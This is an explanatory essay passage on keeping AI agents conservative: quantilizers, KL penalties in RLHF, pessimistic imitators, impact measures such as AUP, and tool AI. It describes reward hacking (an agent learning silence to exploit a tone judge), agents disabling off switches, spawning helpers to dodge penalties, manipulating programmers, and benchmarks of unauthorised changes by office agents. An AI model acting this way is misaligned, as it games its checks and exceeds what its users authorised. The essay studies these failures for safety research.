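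The designer can restore the original limit by quantilizing whole sequences of decisions, but this gives up most of the benefit. If each of 1,000 decisions earns a random score between 0 and 1 under the base policy, the base policy averages 500 points in total. Quantilizing each decision at 1% gives about 995. Quantilizing the whole sequence at 1% gives only about 524, because high and low scores nearly cancel out over so many decisions, so even the best 1% of sequences are close to average. For long jobs, a designer therefore has to choose between a guarantee that weakens with every step and an agent that barely improves on its base policy.

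### When familiar actions carry hidden effects

The derivation assumed that hidden effects can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption. Carey splits the designer's true score into the proxy the agent sees and a hidden part, and requires only that the hidden part be tolerable on average when people act. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee available if the hidden part has an upper limit, but only pure imitation has any guarantee if the hidden part has no limit in either direction.

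For example, suppose half of the things people ordinarily do have a hidden effect worth 1,000 points and the other half have one worth −1,000, so people break even on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 50% that ranks actions by an unrelated proxy could keep only the bad half. The example is realistic in that any large decision in business or politics has consequences that nobody can add up at the time, some very good and some very bad.

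Carey also tested the idea in three simple simulations. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts, and a neural network learned to copy the best of them. In one simulation, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball player could keep scoring points by trapping the ball between two bumpers for ever.

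The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three simulations. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% also hopped much better than the imitator, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. These networks only approximated a quantilizer, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they do suggest that the approximation can cancel out the gains from quantilizing.

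Nobody has a standard way to train a large quantilizer. One participant in a discussion under an essay from the research group Forethought called it an open problem. A crude substitute, *best-of-K* sampling, is already common. A language model writes *K* replies and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. A reply must be among the *K* to be chosen, so best-of-100 makes no reply more than a hundred times as likely as before, which is the same limit as *q* = 1%. But the limit is relative to what the language model would write, rather than to what a trusted person would do.

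### The penalty used in training language models

Most efforts to keep a language model near a base policy take place during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a *reward model* on people's choices between replies, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, and a language model trained on it alone may learn to exploit its mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual remedy, which is to maximise the average of:

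r(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, and π is the model in training. The *reference policy* π_ref is usually the same model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(*y*) − log π_ref(*y*) over the model's replies. The penalty is high when the model often writes things that the reference would rarely write, and β sets the penalty's weight. If the model gives any probability to a reply that has zero probability under the reference, the penalty is infinite.

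This resembles quantilizing but is a looser restraint. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% has a divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). It can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000. An agent that only has to keep its divergence below 4.6 nats could raise the chance of the same action to about 38%. The divergence is an average, so the agent can stay within the limit while making one exploit far more likely, as long as it changes little else about its behaviour.

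### When the base policy is only a prediction

A more basic problem is that the reference policy is itself trained. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a designer who wants to keep an agent's behaviour close to that of trusted people but has only a model that predicts what those people would do.

Suppose, for example, that a trusted person never takes a certain action. The model that predicts the person doesn't rule the action out, and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that matches the model exactly incurs no penalty, yet it sometimes does what the person never would. Training makes the model give enough probability to the things people do, but it doesn't make the model rule out everything else.

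Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that treats every computer program as a possible description of how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that has predicted people well so far can be altered by adding the instruction "once event *E* has happened, act to get the most reward". If *E* has never happened, the altered program fits the past exactly as well as the original. If the addition takes 30 bits, the altered program has about a billionth of the original's weight. An agent that waits for *E* and then follows the altered program therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, over its life, however extreme its behaviour after *E*.

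More data hardly helps. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Real language models aren't ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. An agent built on the open model Mixtral played a teacher, and Mixtral itself played the student. The agent earned reward when a program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. An ordinary penalty was hard to tune. It was either too weak to stop an exploit that earned reward or so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers instead gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

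With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which the program scored as neutral, worth half a point out of one each time, and a silent conversation had room for a great many turns. The agent used most of its nats in the first few turns, because once a conversation was silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

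A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a one-in-22,000 chance into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher responds to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent diverged further from real people than from the model of them. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small divergence per word is not reassuring.

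The experiment confirms that an agent can easily steer a predictive model into simple, inhuman behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the more alarming part of the theory, in which that behaviour is a general search for reward. The behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward it earns.

Later experiments with the penalty had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, on a model trained to get high scores from an AI judge. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed that the model exploited the first judge to a similar degree at every penalty setting. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped greatly with an ordinary reward model, but the language model did better without it when the reward model was trained to give low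 scores when uncertain.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also replace the penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that exploits tend to occur where a small change in the model would lose much of the reward, so they steer training towards regions where the reward is less sensitive to such changes. This beat the penalty in a range of tests and stopped a small model from fooling its judge in mathematics. They don't show that it would prevent a model from settling on a mistake within those less sensitive regions.

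### Agents that assume the worst

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks for help with whatever is left over. With invented numbers for the airport assistant:

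| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 30% | 35% | 28% | 28% |
| Train | 70% | 65% | 71.9% | 65% |
| False report | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 7% |

An ordinary imitator that averaged the three models would assign the false report a probability of one in 3,000, which an agent could exploit. The cautious imitator assigns it zero probability, so the penalty for sending the report becomes infinite. If the set includes a correct model of the person, the cautious imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action. Keeping an agent close to the imitator then restrains it at least as much as keeping it close to the person would. An earlier proof shows that requests for help become rare over time. But no practical algorithm exists for this kind of imitation, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a handful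 of separately trained models where a catastrophe is possible.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is pessimistic about the world instead of about people. The agent keeps enough models of the world to cover, for example, 95% of its belief, and judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst. If the airline bans the traveller after a false report in one of these models, the report scores badly even if it does well in the others. The agent hands decisions to a mentor, who may be a person, when the mentor seems likely to do better.

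Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that it consults the mentor less and less. They also prove that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never cause any event from a very broad class unless the mentor has caused it first. As with the quantilizer, the designer doesn't have to list the events to avoid.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever even the agent's best plan looks worse than −1, and also at random times so that the agent can learn from mentors.

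If the shortest program that recognises an event is *K* bits long, the agent will never cause the event before a mentor does, provided that:

*L* ≥ 2^(*K* + *C*)

*C* is a constant. Each extra bit in the description of a disaster doubles the *L* required, so protection against anything complicated takes an astronomically large *L*. The limit on how often the agent will need rescuing grows in proportion to *L*. The mentors' regular turns also become rare only slowly. On the schedule in the proof, with a discount rate of 0.99, mentors would still make about 70% of the decisions around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

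Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer could run the agent exactly. They also raise a version of Armstrong's worry, that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Can a cautious agent do anything new?

The common objection to all these designs is that people want advanced AI for things they can't do themselves, and an agent kept near familiar behaviour can't do them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects satisficers and quantilizers on roughly this ground, predicting that they would restrict an AI's planning across the board and significantly reduce its performance. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that the objection applies to their own agent, which can't tell good novelty from bad. Their design may block results that take more skill than any mentor has, along with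 disasters.

Developers have acted on the objection. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for models that reason at length, drops the divergence penalty because such models are supposed to move far from where they started. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the recent models that omit it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a newer copy of the model in training. This keeps training stable, but nothing limits how far the model can eventually move from the original.

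*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a weak reference policy limits how good the agent can become, while a smaller penalty for departing from that policy leaves the agent freer to exploit the proxy. Marklund and colleagues proved that some intermediate penalty can improve on the reference policy, but not that the improvement is large.

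The objection is too strong if it means that the agent can never surpass people. A quantilizer that performs every day at the level of someone's best day in a hundred would outperform that person by a wide margin. Many new results are also long chains of familiar steps. For example, a new proof may contain no line that another mathematician would find strange. But a disaster can also be a chain of familiar steps, as in the trading example, and in both cases the guarantee weakens as the chain gets longer.

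For a single decision, a quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on how much rarer disastrous plans are than useful ones under the base policy. To have a good chance of finding a cure that scientists would find once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million, which can make any disaster a million times as likely. A disaster that had a one-in-a-trillion chance under the base policy would then have at most a one-in-a-million chance, but for one that started at one in a million, the upper limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Nobody knows these probabilities for any real task, and they probably differ greatly between tasks such as designing a drug and running a country's power grid.

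Cohen and colleagues claim that their method offers a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not to the best possible performance. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest raising this limit by using more capable or more adventurous mentors, including AI systems, but someone would first have to establish that those mentors were safe.

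## Can large effects be measured and penalised?

An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world, so that the designer can penalise the AI for changing it. This limits the effects of the AI's actions directly, whereas a quantilizer stays close to a base policy. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) illustrates the aim with a problem that Yudkowsky posed: get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and do nothing else. Making the strawberries takes enormous ability, and the impact measure is meant to keep the AI from doing anything else.

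### A charge for changing the world

Most proposals share a form that Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write as:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the measured impact and μ is the weight given to impact. Suppose R is 1 for the airport assistant's taxi and 200 for the false fault report, because the report delays so many passengers. Their task scores are 930 and 980. With a weight of 1, the totals are 929 and 780, so the assistant orders the taxi. With a weight of 0.1, they are 929.9 and 960, so it sends the report. It orders the taxi at any weight between about 0.25 and 930. Above 930, it scores highest by doing nothing.

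Designers could look for a good weight by starting high, where the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this especially safe. The designers might lower the weight in a million small steps while the AI stays idle, then skip the safe range with the next step and land in the dangerous one. There may also be no safe range. If R gave the taxi 300 units, perhaps because the news that an AI had acted was itself a large effect, the false report would score better than the taxi at every weight.

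The task score needs a cap. An AI that earns a point for every paperclip, without limit, will accept any penalty that comes with enough paperclips. It might seize a country's steelworks despite a penalty of a million points if the steel would make two million paperclips. If the task score u can't exceed 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the AI will never choose a plan whose expected penalty is above 1. Armstrong and Levinstein also want a score near the cap to be fairly easy to reach, and they put no cap on the penalty.

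To define R, they compare the world as it is with the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They make the second world a real possibility by sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then describe each possible future by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the measure is:

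R = max | P(*V* | on) − P(*V* | off) |

*V* is a list of values for all these facts, and the maximum runs over every possible list. They argue that an AI could hardly gain great power without changing some of the facts. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the AI only estimates how much its own existence changes their probabilities.

Taken literally, the formula can miss a large change. Suppose the facts were 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the AI loaded the coin to land heads 90% of the time. No exact sequence of tosses would gain more than about 0.00003 in probability, so R would be tiny. Comparing the tosses one at a time would reveal the change, because the probability of heads on each toss would rise by 0.4. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the formula could work, and they sketch other measures. One measures how much evidence a later investigator would need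 to tell whether the AI had ever been on.

### What the agent could still do

Nobody can compute probabilities for billions of facts about the world, so later researchers looked for something a program could calculate. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the situations that an action puts out of reach. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as:

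Reach(*x* → *y*) = max E[γ^*N*]

*N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, and the maximum is over its policies. The discount rate γ is at most 1, and when it equals 1 the formula gives the chance of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| states:

d(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(Reach(*s*′ → *z*) − Reach(*s* → *z*), 0)

Here *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is the state it is compared with, and *z* runs over every state.

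In one of their grid worlds, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways into open space. Suppose that γ = 1 and that all 40 arrangements of agent and box are reachable at the start. If the sideways push leaves 36 reachable and the push into the corner leaves 8, the penalties are 4/40 = 0.1 and 32/40 = 0.8. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the exact starting arrangement, gives both pushes the maximum penalty, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box either way. It also gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because neither can be undone.

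*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it never pursues, and penalise any change in how well it *could* pursue them:

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(*s*, ∅)

R(*s*, *a*) is now the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*. Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the most that the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking that action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight. With invented numbers for a factory robot:

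| Action | Tidy the floor | Stack crates | Paint widgets | Penalty before weighting | Penalty if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push a crate into open space | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Push a crate into a corner | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Disable the off switch | 19 | 19 | 19 | 0.90 | 0 |

The last row shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Disabling the off switch only improves the robot's prospects, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. AUP therefore directly counters the tendency that Turner later analysed in the theorems on power.

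The measure concerns the agent's own abilities, though, which can be a poor guide to harm. A false fault report would hardly change the airport assistant's ability to achieve most goals, so the penalty would be small unless the designer included a goal such as getting the other passengers to their connections.

### From grid worlds to SafeLife

The first tests used worlds of a few dozen states. Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability and with an ordinary agent in five of them:

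| What the agent should not do | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bump into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disable its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

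The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated, so preserving its ability to pursue a few random goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the one the designer forgot to specify. They also expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used the same comparison state as AUP and penalised gains. The results are therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for attainable utility itself. The AUP agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world.

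*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. One careless move can set off changes that spread for a long time. The paper describes impact measures as needing more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP there the following year. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with what they would have become without the agent. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced after the agent had moved around at random.

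| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

Using just one random goal worked surprisingly well, but even in the best result, more than a quarter of the damage remained. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the still worlds, though the agent earned less reward. In the world where new cells kept appearing, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP's results also depended heavily on the weight of its penalty. When the researchers raised the weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

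### Measuring the side effects of language models

A language model that answers email has no list of states, and nobody can calculate the most it could achieve on an auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's penalty but replace those calculations with ratings from weaker models. Each overseer *i* gives an action a score q_i, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of:

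U(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |q_i(*s*, *a*) − q_i(*s*, a₀)|

Here a₀ is a cautious default action. The weight rises by η(1 − α) after a step with a violation and falls by ηα after a step without one, where α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate and η is the update's step size.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which annotators have marked ethical violations such as lying and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its options. In one of the two games they used:

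| Tolerated violations | Actual violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest setting, the penalty removed about 40% of the violations without reducing reward. But the method increases the penalty's weight only after a violation has happened. With the step size in this test and a 5% target, one violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each step without a violation lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen clean steps cancel the increase. This is a sensible way to hold petty theft at 5%, but it is useless against an irreversible disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

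*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also compares what an agent changed with what the user authorised. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed the changes each request permitted, and a program counted any other change as collateral damage. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The models did worst on ambiguous requests. For example, if a user asked for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to be forwarded and there were two, the models should have asked which one. Across all the ambiguous tasks, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. A rule requiring confirmation cut the damage by 52–71% in the three models tested with it, but the share of goals achieved fell by 13–17 percentage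 points. Newer models may do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic computer work.

This kind of measure is easy to check because a program can replay every change. But it records only whether a change was authorised, not how much it matters, so a needless comment on a ticket and a message to the wrong customer both count as violations. Someone must also write down in advance what each request permits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that showing this list to the agent spoils the test, because the agent can then match its actions against the text instead of working out where the job ends. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, deleting the statement of scope from the prompt raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude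 Code from 0.0% to 17.1%.

A third approach, a much simpler form of relative reachability, rates tools in advance by how reversible their effects are. *POLAR* (2026) gives full marks to an action with an exact inverse, fewer to one that can only be compensated for, and none to one that is irreversible or has effects outside the system. If a refund loses 10% in fees, the purchase scores at most 0.9. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools into five classes. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 matched the draft, which suggests that reversibility is hard to judge even for office software. Labels also help only if they change what the agent does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models to ask before any destructive action, but the habit carried over only partly to tools the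 models had never seen.

### Compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a comparison state, and each of the three main candidates gives the agent a reason to do something strange.

The simplest baseline for measuring an agent's effects is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a miniature sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty took the sushi off the belt to prevent this, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it. In a larger world, such an agent would have a reason to stop people from changing anything.

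Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats in that world too. But the agent may then undo its own work. In another test, it earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Most versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

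The third option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. This step-by-step comparison passed both tests, and it remains the best of the three. However, it depends on doing nothing being safe, as it is for a chatbot that stays silent for a minute but not for a system running a power grid. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee over the passengers, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one for every task.

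### Disturbances that never stop spreading

Any action moves air, and a slightly different breeze today can lead to a different storm next year. Every action eventually changes nearly everything, so if R counts physical differences, all actions carry about the same penalty and the penalty doesn't affect which one the AI chooses.

The usual reply is to count only the effects the AI can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but the AI couldn't have foreseen it, so the probabilities it compares hardly change. Similarly, a hurricane depends on so many random events that changing one barely affects its probability.

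This works for noise but less well for consequences that come about through people's actions, and the better the AI is at forecasting, the fewer of those consequences count as noise. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a certain program will ever stop running. The AI knows the answer and foresees that it would prove a theorem engineers need for a new source of energy. Answering would then have a huge foreseeable effect. Refusing might too, if the refusal showed that the question was important. The designer could count only changes within the next hour, but then the penalty would not cover anything that happens later.

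Predictable effects can also be large and unimportant. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human being would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. The designer can avoid that conclusion only by specifying which changes matter, and impact measures were attractive partly because they seemed to make that unnecessary. AUP requires less of this specification, since planetary orbits have little bearing on what a robot can do in a factory, but the designer still has to decide what matters when choosing the auxiliary goals.

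### Undoing the benefits

An AI that cures cancer and then keeps the death rate from falling is behaving like the agent that puts the vase back. The step-by-step comparison is the standard answer. It removes the reason to undo a result later, but not the reason to choose a less beneficial result in the first place. If R includes the foreseeable effects of releasing a cure, the lives it will save count as impact, so a cure that reaches fewer patients gets a smaller penalty. An agent that chooses a whole plan at once, instead of one action at a time, can also include the undoing in its plan.

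Forbidding all reversal would be wrong too. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door on its way to fetch groceries and should close it again. They worry more about reversing old changes, because people may have made decisions that rely on them. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this problem on a small scale. They had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the colleague's work, but an impact measure based only on the final file would have given the method a perfect score, because the file was exactly as the agent had found it. A more careful procedure kept both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but had to leave overlapping edits unresolved.

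### Effects that arrive later or through others

Comparing the result of an action with the result of doing nothing for a moment misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time the vase breaks, it is on the belt in both of the worlds being compared.

The penalty for disabling an off switch can be far too small if it compares acting now with waiting just one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth one point per step, with Turner and colleagues' discount rate of 0.996. Staying on for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, it loses only 1 point by waiting, so the penalty for disabling the switch now is 1 instead of 250. Turner and colleagues fix this by having the agent imagine taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps,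 and compare the result with doing nothing throughout. With this change, the agent left the switch alone. The fix works for effects that appear within the imagined period. Krakovna and colleagues extend the period indefinitely, but their method assumes that nothing happens by chance, and they used a perfect model of the environment to calculate the results of doing nothing.

Other agents are harder to account for. AUP penalises an agent for gaining abilities. Naiff and Goel report an argument that an agent can avoid this penalty by building a helper agent that it doesn't control and letting the helper gather the resources, since the helper's abilities don't count as the first agent's. A penalty for *losing* abilities doesn't have this loophole, because building a helper doesn't restore what the first agent has lost. But if the designer penalised only losses, the agent could disable its off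 switch without penalty. I know of no version that closes both loopholes, and helpers are a realistic worry now that software agents routinely start other agents.

Two AIs can also unintentionally hide each other's impact. If each would finish the job alone if the other stopped, each can correctly calculate that its own work makes no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss the related case of many low-impact AIs whose decisions add up to a large change. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem and can't rule out others.

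### When the task is to change the world

Some of the most valuable jobs are supposed to have large effects. An AI that obeyed a strict impact limit would let an asteroid hit the Earth, because deflecting it would change almost every fact about the future.

Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest answer is to exempt the AI's message to its users from the penalty. The AI then has no reason to act through any other channel, but the message may be just as dangerous. A safer version uses a result that could have come about by luck. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and that if nobody had switched it on, a random process would have picked one instead. The AI has to keep the world close to one in which the random process happened to pick the best performer. It can therefore make a one-in-a-thousand outcome very likely, but it is penalised for any effect that the lucky pick wouldn't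 have had.

Armstrong and Levinstein divide the job of deflecting the asteroid between two AIs. A laser needs two coordinates to hit its target, and each AI supplies one while calculating its impact as if the other AI were switched off. On that assumption the laser will miss, so supplying the correct coordinate has almost no impact. People then combine the two coordinates and deflect the asteroid. The scheme works only if neither AI can observe the other. If two robots met beside the laser, each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

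These methods suit jobs in which people can specify the useful output exactly. A cancer cure is harder, because its benefits spread through hospitals, families and national budgets. If the designer exempts everything that follows from the cure, the exemption also covers the harm done by a cure that copies itself and consumes living things. Telling the benefits from the harm requires knowledge of what people want. A measure that can't make this distinction could still be useful for reporting. The AI would list the largest effects it expected, and people would approve or reject them, but they would need to be confident that nothing large was missing from the list.

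### Why zero impact is an extreme target

Suppose an AI has cured its patient and has the highest possible task score, and the impact penalty R compares the world with one in which nobody switched the AI on. The AI can now raise its total score only by reducing R, and it can always find a little more impact to remove. Its work has disturbed the air, so it has a reason to build a weather-control system that returns every storm to its original course. It also has a reason to manipulate its programmers into living as they would have lived without it.

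If R has no mistakes, it would penalise a weather-control system far more than the system reduced the penalty elsewhere, because the system is itself an enormous change. But a maximiser searches for the plan with the lowest *measured* impact, and if R has a flaw, that plan may well be one whose effects R fails to register. The step-by-step comparison helps because it gives doing nothing an impact of exactly zero and leaves a finished agent with nothing to tidy up. While the agent is still working, though, it searches every way of doing the job for the one that R scores lowest.

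Low impact therefore seems to need mild optimisation, so that the agent stops looking once the impact is low enough. But a satisficer may still flood the workshop, so mild optimisation also needs low impact. Krakovna and colleagues note that quantilizing helps prevent side effects but does not provide a way to measure them.

Suppose the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron and an impact of at most 5 units. It could carry two buckets, which has an impact of 3, but not flood the workshop, which has an impact of 400. It would have no reason to control the weather to cut the impact of carrying the buckets from 3 to 0.001, because an impact of 3 is already acceptable. An extreme plan could still pass if its R score were wrongly below 5. If the broomstick picked among the acceptable plans as a quantilizer would, it would rarely choose such a plan, provided that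 people rarely do.

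## Can an AI be denied the power to act on a large scale?

An airport assistant with no way to contact the airline can't send it a false fault report, even if its utility function scores that action highly. Limiting an AI's powers doesn't depend on the AI having a more modest goal or on anyone having a formula for harm. The limit restrains a maximiser and a quantilizer equally well, as long as the AI can't get around it.

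Every useful system needs some powers, so the designer has to choose which ones to withhold. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and that developers should not build a system with all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold excels at predicting the shapes of proteins but can't do other jobs. A plain chatbot can discuss anything but does nothing between questions. Most older proposals for limiting an AI's powers give up either autonomy or generality.

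### Leaving the last step to a person

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but does not seek to maximise any utility.

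*Tools versus agents*, another forum post, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a *tool AI* describes it to the user, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that would also score well. As a tool, the airport assistant would list the false fault report at 980, the taxi at 930 and the train at 890. It would also mention that the report would make other passengers miss their connections, so most travellers would take the taxi.

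The two definitions share their first step, so a tool may search for extreme plans just as hard as an agent does. A programmer could turn this tool into an agent with a short loop that queries it for the best action, carries that action out, feeds back the result and repeats. Even without the loop, the tool can still show its user a harmful plan. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans: killing everybody, or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal.

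Nobody would follow the first plan if the tool described it that plainly. The harder case is a plan that no reader can check, such as a new molecule or ten thousand lines of code. If the tool's summary leaves out a disastrous effect, the person who follows the plan causes the disaster in the tool's place. Unlike a tool that designs medicines, Google Maps avoids this problem because its plans consist of existing roads, and a bad route wastes an afternoon at most.

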